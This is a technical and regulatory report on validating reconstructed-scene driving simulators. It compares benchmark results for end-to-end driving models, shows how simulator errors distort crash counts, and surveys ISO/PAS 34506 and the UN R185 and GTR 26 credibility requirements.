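|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 980 | 8 |
| Failed in simulation | 7 | 5 |

The real drive and its simulated copy have the same pass-or-fail result in 98.5% of the pairs. But the simulator missed 8 of the 13 real failures, and 7 of the 12 failures it reported were false alarms. Most of the agreement comes from easy drives that almost any simulator would get right. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting routine scenarios separately from those close to the limit between passing and failing, where an error of half a metre or a tenth of a second can change the result.

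## Safety tests run in reconstructed scenes

Engineers run safety tests in the simulator to find out how the driving system fails. Any remaining error in the simulator directly affects the number of crashes they report.

### Staging crashes with NeuroNCAP

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built *NeuroNCAP*, an early public test of this kind that is now mainly of historical interest. They modelled it on the collision-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. They rebuilt 14 drives from the nuScenes dataset with NeuRAD, removed all moving traffic except one vehicle, and put that vehicle on a collision course with the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle kept its speed and steering, it would crash after about four seconds.

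In each scenario, another vehicle is stationary in the lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. *Neural Rendering for Safety-critical Autonomous Driving Simulation*, a shorter version of the work, lists ten stationary, five frontal and five side scenarios, all designed by hand. The team ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

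A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

4 × max(0, 1 − v_i / v_r)

where v_i is the impact speed and v_r the impact speed if the ego vehicle had done nothing. Slowing from 15 to 6 m/s before impact therefore earns 2.4 points.

The team tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end driving networks from 2023 that also output the objects they detect. An optional correction step pushes the planned path away from those objects. UniAD normally includes this step and VAD doesn't. For comparison, a simple rule kept the vehicle at constant speed and braked if UniAD's detections put an object less than two seconds ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision:

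| Driving software | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 2.65 |
| UniAD, network alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 0.73 |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 1.84 |
| VAD, network alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 0.66 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 2.75 |

UniAD's network alone hit most of the stationary cars. The braking rule, which serves as a control, used UniAD's own detections from the same kind of rendered images and avoided over 90% of the cars, so they were clear enough to detect.

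Ljungbergh and colleagues also tested UniAD and VAD on real and rendered images along the recorded drives. UniAD's detection score was 0.490 on real images and 0.489 on rendered ones, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The average error of the planned path over three seconds rose from 1.16 to 1.24 m for UniAD and from 1.01 to 1.16 m for VAD. In the edited scenes, UniAD detected the stationary car in 97% to 98% of cases at distances of 5 to 25 m, counting detections up to 2 m off.

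These checks make it unlikely that invisible cars caused the crashes. They don't rule out rendering effects altogether, because each network's planner uses internal features as well as the list of detected objects. Nobody staged the same encounters with a real car. The simulated car had no braking delay or tyre friction, and the team left out pedestrians because NeuRAD blurs them.

### How AlpaSim runs a test

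NVIDIA's AlpaSim divides the work among separate programs that a central runtime connects. At each step:

1. The renderer draws the camera images from the ego vehicle's current position.
2. The driver, which is the software under test, plans a path from those images.
3. The controller turns the path into steering and acceleration and calculates the vehicle's movement.
4. The traffic program moves the other road users.
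5. The physics program keeps the vehicles on the reconstructed ground.

According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim checks for collisions and road departures using a ground surface and map, separately from the rendered images. This gives exact scores, but the ego vehicle can crash into a car that the renderer drew badly.

NVIDIA's 2026 driving challenge ran AlpaSim at ten steps per second with replayed traffic. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Lao Siji* that a run scores zero if the vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m or more from its route. Otherwise the score is min(p/0.8, 1), where p is the distance covered relative to the recorded driver, so a vehicle that gets 60% as far scores 0.75. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that AlpaSim counts the tested vehicle as at fault for front and side impacts but not for being hit from behind.

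### Results for Alpamayo and py123d_garage

Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of open driving models, which output a written explanation along with a planned path. The model card for the first version, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), reports an AlpaSim score of 0.73 ± 0.01 on 910 reconstructed scenarios, without defining the score. Later results carry the same name but often use another scale:

| Model | Scenes | Score | Source |
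|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 910 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | NVIDIA |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 913 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | NVIDIA |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 913 | 1.50 ± 0.13 | NVIDIA |

The challenge's scale ends at 1, so a score of 1.50 must use a different scale. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.610 on the challenge's scale over 433 scenes. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) gives the same model 0.45 when only events it caused count, and 0.23 when all events count. If each number were labeled only "AlpaSim score", a reader could conclude that the model had become three times better or worse. The gap between Alpamayo 2 Super and Alpamayo 1.5 is also no larger than the stated margin on the newer model's score.

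In November 2026, KE:SAI released version 0.2 of py123d_garage and reported that it drives better in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. The model has 68 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for Alpamayo 1. *LaWanle* lists the model's published score as 76.0% on 441 scenes and measured 0.774 on 433 scenes of its own.

Part of that lead comes from extra information. The model can receive target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on the intended route, and without the route its published score drops to 63.9%, which is within the 95% interval for Alpamayo 1.5 (56.6% to 65.3%). Its training data also included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes. The result is good evidence that a small model can do well in this simulator, but much weaker evidence that it would drive more safely on a road.

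Gao and colleagues scored higher still by adapting openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Their model, Lao Siji, reached 0.907 on the same 433 scenes. After training on human drives alone, the model had scored 0.766 and failed 91 scenes, 56 by leaving the road or route and 15 by hitting something in front. Further training in the simulator raised the score to 0.907 and cut the number of failed scenes to about 35, but front collisions, the kind of failure that matters most in a cut-in, stayed at 15.

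### HUGSIM and RealEngine

Two other simulators differ from AlpaSim in their sensors and traffic:

| | HUGSIM | RealEngine |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sensors | Cameras | Cameras and lidar |
| Recorded data | Over 70 sequences from four datasets | 14 sequences from nuPlan |
| Tests | 436 scenarios | 49 test cases |
| Other traffic | Actors that the simulator updates during the run | Replayed, scripted to create hazards, or driven by further copies of the software |

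*HUGSIM* (2024) describes a simulator based on Gaussian splatting. Its scenarios range in difficulty from easy (80 scenarios) to extreme (103), according to *Latent-WAM++* (2026). At each moment, the simulator scores collisions, road departures, time to collision and comfort. It averages these scores over the run and multiplies the result by the share of the route completed.

Multiplying the score by the share of the route completed stops a vehicle from earning a good score by standing still. The original openpilot had the best collision score of the seven models that Gao and colleagues tested in HUGSIM, 0.819, because it often stalled. It completed only 22% of the route on average and finished last overall, with a score of 0.182. The at-fault score in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* can favor a model that covers little of the route. DriveWAM scored 0.53, ahead of Alpamayo 1.5, while covering only 35% of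 the route.

*RealEngine* reports three kinds of closed-loop test, scored from 0 to 100:

| Driving software | Replayed traffic | Inserted hazards | Several copies of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 61.3 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| TransFuser | 57.9 | 42.2 | 55.0 |
| VAD | 53.0 | 37.0 | 28.8 |
| ST-P3 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 46.3 |

With replayed traffic, all four systems had scored 8 to 13 points higher in open-loop tests. Once the vehicle had to follow the plans, small inconsistencies between successive plans added up, and in some runs it drifted off the road.

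In the hazard tests, VAD, TransFuser and ST-P3 each avoided causing a collision 47.6% of the time. A rule that held the vehicle's speed constant and used no sensors did equally well. The RealEngine team had retrained VAD on different data, so this result gives some independent support to NeuroNCAP's finding that VAD barely reacts to an impending crash. There were only 21 hazard tests, so DiffusionDrive's lead of 9.5 percentage points amounts to two tests.

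### Where the rankings agree

Gao and colleagues ran seven models in several simulators, and *LaWanle* provides matching results for Alpamayo 1.5. Odyssey is another closed-loop benchmark, with longer routes, while NAVSIM is open-loop. Higher is better throughout:

| Model | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 | 88.7 |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
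| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.610 | 0.329 | 19.4 | – |
| openpilot | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 | 80.5 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 90.1 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 91.7 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 89.2 |
| UniAD | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 | – |

Lao Siji and py123d_garage are among the top three in every closed-loop test. WA-JEPA is sixth in AlpaSim but level with them in HUGSIM, where differences of about 0.03 could be chance. WA-JEPA, DrivoR and AutoVLA all rank ahead of Lao Siji and py123d_garage in NAVSIM, an open-loop test, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen differently.

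Familiarity with the simulator explains part of the disagreement. Lao Siji and py123d_garage had trained on scenes from AlpaSim's collection, while UniAD, AutoVLA, DrivoR and WA-JEPA had not, and those four failed at least half of the AlpaSim scenes. Gao and colleagues accept that the low scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with the data. Odyssey doesn't compare the systems on equal terms either, because Lao Siji's training data shared logs with 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes and py123d_garage received points from the recorded route.

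The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Lao Siji scored 0.785, about the same as py123d_garage, when its plans went directly to AlpaSim's controller. Adding a layer that controls speed raised its score to 0.908. Most of the gain came from a rule that slows the vehicle for a car ahead, and removing it raised front collisions from 15 to 76.

### Traffic that ignores the ego vehicle

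Gao and colleagues made their vehicle stop exactly where the human driver had, and for the same length of time, but this produced no measurable improvement. If the vehicle then set off slightly late, a replayed car behind drove into it because replayed traffic can't react.

Replay can also create collisions that count against the ego vehicle. The team knew the human driver's timing for 35 of the front collisions, and in 31 of them the simulated vehicle was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. At 10 m/s that is 20 m, enough to reach a junction while crossing traffic is still passing. Replayed vehicles don't react to the ego vehicle, though a real driver might have braked. However, several of these collisions, mostly in right turns, were with stationary vehicles, so replay doesn't explain them.

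AlpaSim ignores impacts from behind, which removes many of these false alarms. It also hides a real fault, because a run can still count as safe when the software brakes hard for a car that isn't there and the driver behind can't stop.

Reactive traffic, in which other road users respond to the ego vehicle, avoids the worst of this. NVIDIA announced a learned model of such traffic in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. Simpler models follow rules. In *RECAST*, for example, the other car adjusts its speed but stays on a fixed path.

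A reactive traffic model adds another source of error, because simulated drivers who react faster than real ones make harsh braking look safe. Suppose the ego vehicle makes an emergency stop from 30 m/s with another car 30 m behind at the same speed, and both brake equally hard. The following car loses 30 m of the gap for every second of reaction time. A simulated driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds stops with 15 m to spare, while a real driver who takes 1.5 seconds crashes.

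RealEngine's test with several copies of the same software has a related weakness. TransFuser's score overtakes DiffusionDrive's in that test, but each drove among its own copies, so the two faced different traffic. An easy check is to run a scenario once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic. If the outcome changes, the result depends on an assumption about other drivers, and engineers need real data on how people behave in that situation.

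### How simulator errors distort a failure count

Suppose a release would fail in 1 of every 10,000 real drives of some kind, and a developer simulates 100,000 of them. The simulator misses 20% of the real failures and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 drives that would have been safe. These figures are illustrative. The expected number of flagged runs is

N × [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

where N is the number of runs, p the true failure rate, m the share of failures missed and f the false-alarm rate:

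| | Would fail on the road | Would be safe on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in simulation | 8 | 100 |
| Passed in simulation | 2 | 99,890 |

The simulator flags about 108 runs, of which 8 are real failures. A developer who treated every flagged run as a real failure would estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 930, almost 11 times too high. If the next release halved the true rate, the count would fall only from 108 to 104, less than it would vary by chance with a new set of runs. Using the same scenes for both releases makes the improvement easier to detect if the false alarms recur in the same places.

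A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 may even be too low. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim. E2E Closed Loop Challenge*, a route-generation fault stops 10 of 1,485 public scenarios before the driving software starts. A team that counted these as failures would have nearly 7 false alarms per 1,000 runs from that fault alone. NVIDIA advises working around the fault or excluding those scenarios, and says the private competition scenes are unaffected. Gao and colleagues had a subtler problem with AlpaSim's controller, which steered instead when a plan required harder braking than the vehicle could manage, making the car spin in 32 of 433 scenes.

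Because failures are rare, engineers can repeat the flagged runs with a better method. If a second simulator has the same error rates but makes its errors independently, it will confirm on average 6.4 of the 8 real failures and 0.1 of the 100 false alarms. But independence is hard to achieve, because two simulators that use the same log share its calibration and tracking errors. If half the false alarms recur, 50 remain. Swapping only the renderer, as *NVIDIA OmniDreams* did within AlpaSim, leaves the controller and traffic unchanged, so it can't expose errors in either.

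A track test gives stronger evidence than a simulation. No team could stage 100,000 encounters on a track, but it could group 108 flagged runs by cause and stage one example of each cause with a real vehicle and an inflatable car. The track won't reproduce the original street, so passing there doesn't rule out a failure that depended on glare or an unusual background.

Repeating flagged runs won't find the two failures that the simulator missed, and requiring a second simulator to confirm each flagged failure raises the number missed to 3.6. A random check of 1,000 passed runs would have about a 2% chance of including either of the original two. Engineers are more likely to find missed failures by repeating the passed runs with the smallest safety margins and those that rely on the parts of the simulator they trust least.

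### Where and when the fleet drove

Even a simulator without errors can test only the situations in its library. NVIDIA's public driving dataset is unusually broad, covering 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities, but it averages only about 40 minutes per city. A recording that short is unlikely to include a local flood, a football crowd or winter weather.

The average failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the logs. For example, software might fail once per million kilometres by day and five times per million at night. Tests using logs from a fleet that drove 5% of its distance at night would give an average of 1.2 failures per million kilometres, but a robotaxi service that drives 40% of its distance at night should expect 2.6. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each condition by its share of the planned service, but only if the library has logs from that condition.

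Running many tests in a few places can make results look more certain than they are. NeuroNCAP's 2,000 runs per model come from 20 scenarios on 14 recorded drives, so an unusual feature of one street can affect hundreds of runs. *RECAST* accounted for this by treating each of its nine scenes as a unit when calculating confidence intervals, which is why the intervals are wide.

### From crash rates to risk per kilometre

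NeuroNCAP's collision rate of 50.7% for VAD with correction says nothing about how often VAD would crash in traffic, because the team built every scenario to end in a crash unless the vehicle reacted. To turn such results into a risk, engineers need to know how often each kind of encounter occurs:

crashes per kilometre = Σ λ_i p_i

Here λ_i is the number of encounters of type i per kilometre, and p_i is the share of them that end in a crash. If a very close cut-in happens once per 100,000 km and the software crashes in 2% of them, cut-ins cause one crash per 5 million km. If the frequency estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the risk estimate is too. The simulated cut-ins must also have the same mix of gaps and speeds as real ones, since software that avoids a crash with a 20 m gap may fail at 5 m.

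Changing the assumed frequency of each type of encounter can reverse a ranking. NeuroNCAP gives stationary, frontal and side encounters equal weight, and UniAD with correction then collides slightly less often than the simple braking rule (68.7% against 69.9%). If each of the 20 scenarios had equal weight instead, the braking rule would collide less often (54.8% against 60.2%). Neither set of weights comes from traffic data.

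Developers can count common manoeuvres in their own logs, but for the rarest ones they may have only an upper limit on frequency. If a fleet has driven 10 million km without a particular encounter, its true frequency is probably below 3 per 10 million km, with 95% confidence. If the software crashes in half of the simulated versions, and the real crash rate would be the same, that limit implies at most 1.5 crashes per 10 million km from this encounter.

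## What standards and approval rules require of a simulator

To approve an automated vehicle, an authority needs grounds for believing that the developer's simulator would have exposed important failures, so a simulated crash rate is not enough by itself. Most of the rules on simulator evidence date from 2026, and some do not apply yet.

### How simulation enters a safety case

Developers present their evidence in a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a robotaxi yields to pedestrians at a particular junction at dusk, and support the claim with 10,000 simulated approaches in which the vehicle always stopped in time.

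Those runs support the claim only if a vehicle that stops in the simulator would also stop on the road. The developer therefore needs a separate argument that the simulator is accurate enough for this junction, these lighting conditions and these pedestrians. Credibility means the documented grounds for trusting a simulator for one stated purpose, so a simulator that is credible for testing lane keeping at noon may not be credible for testing how a vehicle responds to pedestrians at dusk.

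Under the University of York's safety guidance, developers must validate a simulator before they rely on it heavily in a safety case or use it to cut back real-world tests. The university also considers simulation better at showing how a vehicle handles known hazards than unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles are always necessary.

Even a simulator that matched reality perfectly would not be enough to establish the claim. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the conclusion also depends on which scenarios the team chose and how it defined a pass. If the 10,000 runs include no children, or count a vehicle that stops on the crossing as having yielded, the result is misleading.

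Developers also have to show that the test software works as specified. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, requires this of every test tool used to verify safety-critical decisions, according to ASAM's *The trustworthiness of test environments*. But a renderer can meet its specification and still draw pedestrians too brightly, so this check does not replace comparing the simulation with the real street.

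### ISO/PAS 34506

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments, in October 2026. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a provisional document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that ISO/PAS 34506 is the first international scheme of its kind. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, led the work.

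The scheme assesses a simulation environment's performance, how its makers developed it, and how a test team uses it. Good performance alone is a weak reason to trust a simulator, because it may become less accurate if its developers change the code without retesting it. An engineer can also misuse an accurate simulator, for example by drawing conclusions about wet nights from a scene recorded on a dry afternoon.

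The criteria cover both open-loop and closed-loop set-ups. A draft scope that ISO (2026) registered in March gave two examples, software-in-the-loop testing and model-in-the-loop testing, which uses a model of the driving software instead of the finished code. For a reconstructed scene, the obvious open-loop evidence is a comparison of the driving system's detections on a log and on its simulated copy, and the obvious closed-loop evidence is a set of paired drives.

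ISO/PAS 34506 doesn't apply to individual simulation models, such as a lidar model or a model of the vehicle's movement, or to the performance of the driving system. A company therefore can't use it to qualify a renderer on its own, and a vehicle that passes tests in a qualified environment isn't necessarily safe.

Earlier frameworks had the opposite gap. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), published four months before the ISO document, compares five approaches to credibility and finds that all of them assess standalone models. Extending them to a chain of models is unsolved, partly because suppliers and carmakers often can't share the necessary test data.

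Small errors in a chain of simulated components can add up. Suppose the simulated camera lets the software detect a pedestrian 0.1 seconds too early, the simulated computer responds 0.1 seconds too fast, and the simulated brakes take effect 0.1 seconds too soon. Each error might pass a check of its own component, but together they give a vehicle travelling at 11 m/s an extra 3.3 m in which to stop. Testing the complete environment can reveal the total error, but engineers still need the component tests to find its sources.

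The scope doesn't specify a rendering method, so it doesn't exclude reconstructed scenes or generative world models. However, Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British driving-software company that contributed to the document, told Highways News that he looked forward to the document developing further "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". That suggests the newest methods still need more specific criteria. For instance, there may be no real street to compare a generated one with, so an assessor would have to decide what counts as accurate.

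### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

In 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum that writes international vehicle rules completed two sets of rules for automated driving. Both have the same technical basis and cover systems that perform the whole driving task under defined conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

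The two texts have different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) belongs to a 1958 agreement under which participating countries, including Japan and those of the EU, recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China. GTR 26 is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

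UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that countries established the GTR by consensus on 24 June, with the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom among those voting for it. R185 is not yet adopted, although some reports say it is. On 30 July, the UN (2026) notified governments that the text would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries objected within six months. Without those objections, it enters into force at the end of January 2027.

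Manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, explains what the draft GTR asked for. Manufacturers have to:

- describe their simulation tools and the range of uses for which those tools are valid;
- document assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, with numerical estimates of error;
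- compare simulated with real results and explain any differences;
- keep records that link each simulation to the safety claim it supports.

The draft rules are detailed about process but set no minimum level of fidelity for a simulator. According to London, simulation quality must be proportionate to the risk, so a manufacturer can use a simple simulator for a low-risk question. London works for rFpro, which sells detailed simulators and gains from stricter requirements. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers and has the opposite interest, gave a compatible account of the same draft. It called the simulator requirements "extremely prescriptive" because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff, and complained that they set no benchmark for sufficient validation.

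### How the three kinds of test combine

R185 calls for evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* goes through the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must explain how it chose its scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and technical failures. It must also set metrics and targets for how fully the scenarios cover the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Assessors then check whether the combined results from the three kinds of test cover enough to support the safety case.

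For the dusk junction, engineers can simulate thousands of combinations of walking speed, clothing and timing. A track test can show how far the real vehicle travels after it starts to brake. Road driving can reveal behaviour that they did not think to simulate, such as a pedestrian who waves the vehicle on. If one kind of test leaves a gap, the manufacturer has to justify the gap or fill it with another kind of test.

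Road tests are one of the three kinds of evidence R185 requires, though a large mileage total does not by itself show which situations the vehicle encountered. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence under R185.

Coverage and credibility are separate requirements. A team could reach full coverage by simulating every combination of lighting and walking speed in its plan, even if the simulator renders every pedestrian incorrectly.

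### Who checks the simulator

A national approval authority reviews the safety case under R185, and an assessor designated by the country reviews it under the GTR. During the negotiations, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on fixed tests with pass marks (recorded in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). Much therefore depends on how well the assessor can judge the manufacturer's argument for its simulator.

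During the same negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities would also apply to those receiving an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. Other countries recognise that approval, so one authority's judgement of a simulator can give access to many markets.

Assessors also run or witness confirmatory tests. In April 2026, *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE International, suggested wording that would let an assessor request further scenarios and use confirmatory tests to verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), proposed the same month, would let assessors run confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope of the simulation tools.

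A confirmatory test in the manufacturer's own simulator can expose a misreported result or a badly chosen set of scenarios. But if the simulator makes pedestrians too easy to detect, the assessor's run will repeat the error. At least some confirmatory tests of a perception claim therefore need a real vehicle.

Both proposals concern a guidance document on how to interpret the rules. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) says the guidance could be adopted in March 2027. R185 may therefore be in force for over a month before authorities have the final guidance.

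### From UN guidelines to EU law

These requirements go back to UN guidelines on a "new assessment/test method" for automated driving, known as NATM. The guidelines divide a simulator's credibility into five properties:

- capability, meaning what it can simulate and the risks of relying on it;
- accuracy, meaning how closely it reproduces real data;
- correctness, meaning whether its data and algorithms are sound;
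- usability, meaning the training and processes that people need in order to use it properly;
- fitness for purpose, meaning whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions under assessment.

The guidelines also recommend comparing virtual tests with physical tests and, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note, justifying any extrapolation to scenarios the comparison did not cover. In a reconstructed scene, such extrapolation includes views from positions off the recorded path.

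The EU adopted this approach early. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set rules for approving fully automated vehicles, including criteria for accepting results from virtual tools. The Commission amended it in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has also published technical guidance on assessing such tools. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance also contains credibility principles, although it leaves the driver responsible for the vehicle.

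UNECE's *ADS* (2024), a draft that negotiators received in July 2024, turned the UN guidelines on simulator credibility into provisions for the new rules. Manufacturers that already document their simulators for EU approval should therefore find much of R185 familiar.

### China, the United States and Britain

China voted for the GTR and is writing its own national rule. According to UNECE, China's representative said in January 2026 that this rule builds on the GTR draft but adds further and more detailed provisions to suit China's regulatory system. *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (All About Industries, 2026) also reports that the rule will follow the GTR's structure. A manufacturer could probably reuse much of its R185 documentation in China, but approval elsewhere would not guarantee that its simulator meets the additional provisions.

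In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a model before sale. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. The road-safety regulator NHTSA published the draft GTR for comment in January. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each country in the 1998 agreement should begin the process of adopting all or part of an established GTR, or explain in writing why it can't. The American vote in June did not by itself require anyone to qualify a simulator.

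US law also makes the GTR hard to copy directly, because federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the GTR as a whole but argued that "a competent and careful human driver" was not a measurable standard and that third-party assessors might lack the technical capacity to judge automated driving systems.

Britain is a party to the 1958 agreement, so R185 will apply there once it enters into force unless the government objects or opts out. Britain and the European Commission have also proposed rules based on R185 that would let manufacturers replace some physical tests in other vehicle regulations with virtual ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers could still choose the physical tests.

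### A junction at dusk

Suppose a developer has reconstructed a junction from its logs and wants to support the claim that, on a dry road in the 30 minutes after sunset, its driving system approaches at up to 40 km/h and stops before the crossing for any pedestrian who has stepped onto it at least three seconds before the vehicle would arrive. The figures below are illustrative.

The developer must first define the range of conditions over which the simulator is valid, which here excludes rain. Under a clear sky, daylight falls from roughly 400 lux at sunset to about 3 lux half an hour later, and the street lamps come on during that time. One drive past the junction takes perhaps 20 seconds and captures a single light level, which the reconstruction stores as part of the scene, so the developer needs recordings from several times within the half hour. It should also list the pedestrians it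 has checked, including children and people in dark clothing, and state how far the vehicle may stray from the recorded path.

For the sensor evidence, engineers withhold frames that contain real pedestrians and compare what the driving system detects in the recorded and simulated versions. They need the distance at which the software first detects each pedestrian, broken down by light level and clothing, as an average over the whole junction is of little use. They also need to check pedestrians inserted into the scene, because most of the simulated tests will use those. One way is to record a volunteer crossing the closed junction, leave that recording out of the reconstruction, and insert a digital pedestrian with the same clothing and movements.

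Next come paired tests. The team closes the junction, moves a pedestrian dummy across it, drives the vehicle towards it 30 times with the same software release, and repeats each approach in simulation. In every run it measures how far short of the crossing the vehicle stops. Suppose the real vehicle stops on average 0.3 m closer to the crossing than the simulated one, and the difference varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The team can turn this into a safety margin:

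margin = b + k·s = 0.3 + 2.22 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 m

Here b is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and k depends on the number of pairs. For 30 pairs, a k of 2.22 gives 95% confidence that the margin covers at least 95% of differences, provided they follow a normal distribution. A simulated stop only 1 m short of the crossing is therefore not enough evidence that the real vehicle would stop in time. With 10 pairs, k rises to 2.91 and the margin to about 1.5 m.

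The margin accounts for ordinary variation but not for the vehicle failing to detect the pedestrian at all, which would produce a far larger difference. Even if the real vehicle stops in all 30 runs, the true rate of such failures could be as high as 9.5%, at the same 95% confidence. The developer has to support that part of the claim with much larger sensor comparisons and with dusk drives elsewhere. Those drives are good evidence about the perception software, but they reveal less about glare from a particular shop window at this junction.

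The developer also needs to record the random settings of each run and the exact version of everything that affects the result: the driving software, renderer, reconstructed scene, sensor calibration, pedestrian models and vehicle model. Otherwise, if the vehicle later hits someone at the junction, investigators can't repeat the tests that supported its approval.

### Changes that force requalification

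A qualification applies to one combination of simulator, vehicle and purpose. If part of that combination changes, the developer has to work out which evidence still holds:

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New camera | Image noise, exposure and colour in low light | Sensor comparisons at each light level, then paired tests |
| New renderer | Everything that depends on simulated sensor data | Sensor comparisons, paired tests and earlier simulated runs |
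| Update to the driving software | Agreement between its real and simulated detections | The new release on the same real and simulated logs, with paired tests if agreement changes |
| New brakes or tyres | Stopping distance | Braking tests, then paired tests |
| New street lamps at the junction | Lighting in the scene | A new recording and reconstruction |

The software update is the easiest to overlook because the simulator itself hasn't changed. But the results for PETR and BEVFormer showed that equally accurate perception models can react differently to the same rendering flaws, so an update can still widen the gap between simulation and reality.

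Developers may update their software every few weeks, and closing a junction each time would be impractical. They could instead run the sensor comparisons automatically for every release and repeat the paired tests when agreement falls below a preset limit. Nora Harlammert, a consultant at dSPACE, told Autonomous Vehicle International that simulation models need their own validation cycle alongside the product's. She also said a continuous supply of real-world data is needed to check that operating conditions have not changed.

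### Fixed thresholds or judgement

Fixed numerical thresholds would make approvals easier to compare and harder to manipulate. If every simulator had to reach the same detection agreement on the same recordings, a small authority could check the result without employing specialists in neural rendering, and manufacturers would know when they had done enough. Thresholds would also reduce reliance on companies' own accounts of their tools. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* identifies this reliance as a major weakness of existing frameworks, especially when an outside supplier provides the model.

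The same simulator error can be harmless in one test and change the result of another. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 11 m/s takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs about 15.6 m to stop. If the simulated vehicle detects pedestrians 0.2 seconds too early, it gains an extra 2.2 m. When a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the vehicle stops in time with or without the error. At 15 m, it stops in simulation but hits the pedestrian in reality. An error threshold strict enough for the 15 m case would reject simulators that are adequate at 20 m, while a looser one would approve a simulator that gives the wrong result at 15 m.

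London adds that a simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it, which makes products hard to compare. An ASAM group is working on common measures of simulation quality. A manufacturer could also raise an average score by including many easy scenes.

Fixed criteria work best when the test procedure is also fixed. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual testing combines qualification of the simulation model with physical checks, and allows the simulation to assume perfect perception within the specified procedure. This approach is reasonable for a standard manoeuvre with a well-understood purpose, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether a camera detects someone in a dark coat at dusk.

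For reconstructed scenes, a better compromise is probably to standardise the method and let the error limit depend on the claim being made. The manufacturer would state the largest acceptable error before testing and explain why a larger one could change the result. The assessor would choose some of the real scenarios used for comparison. This leaves room for judgement but prevents the manufacturer from picking a limit after seeing the data.

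UN negotiators have not agreed on what to require of simulators for the wider use of virtual testing. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), which reports on a workshop in May, lists uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills among the unresolved points. The same issues remained open after a later workshop, and participants proposed meeting again in January.
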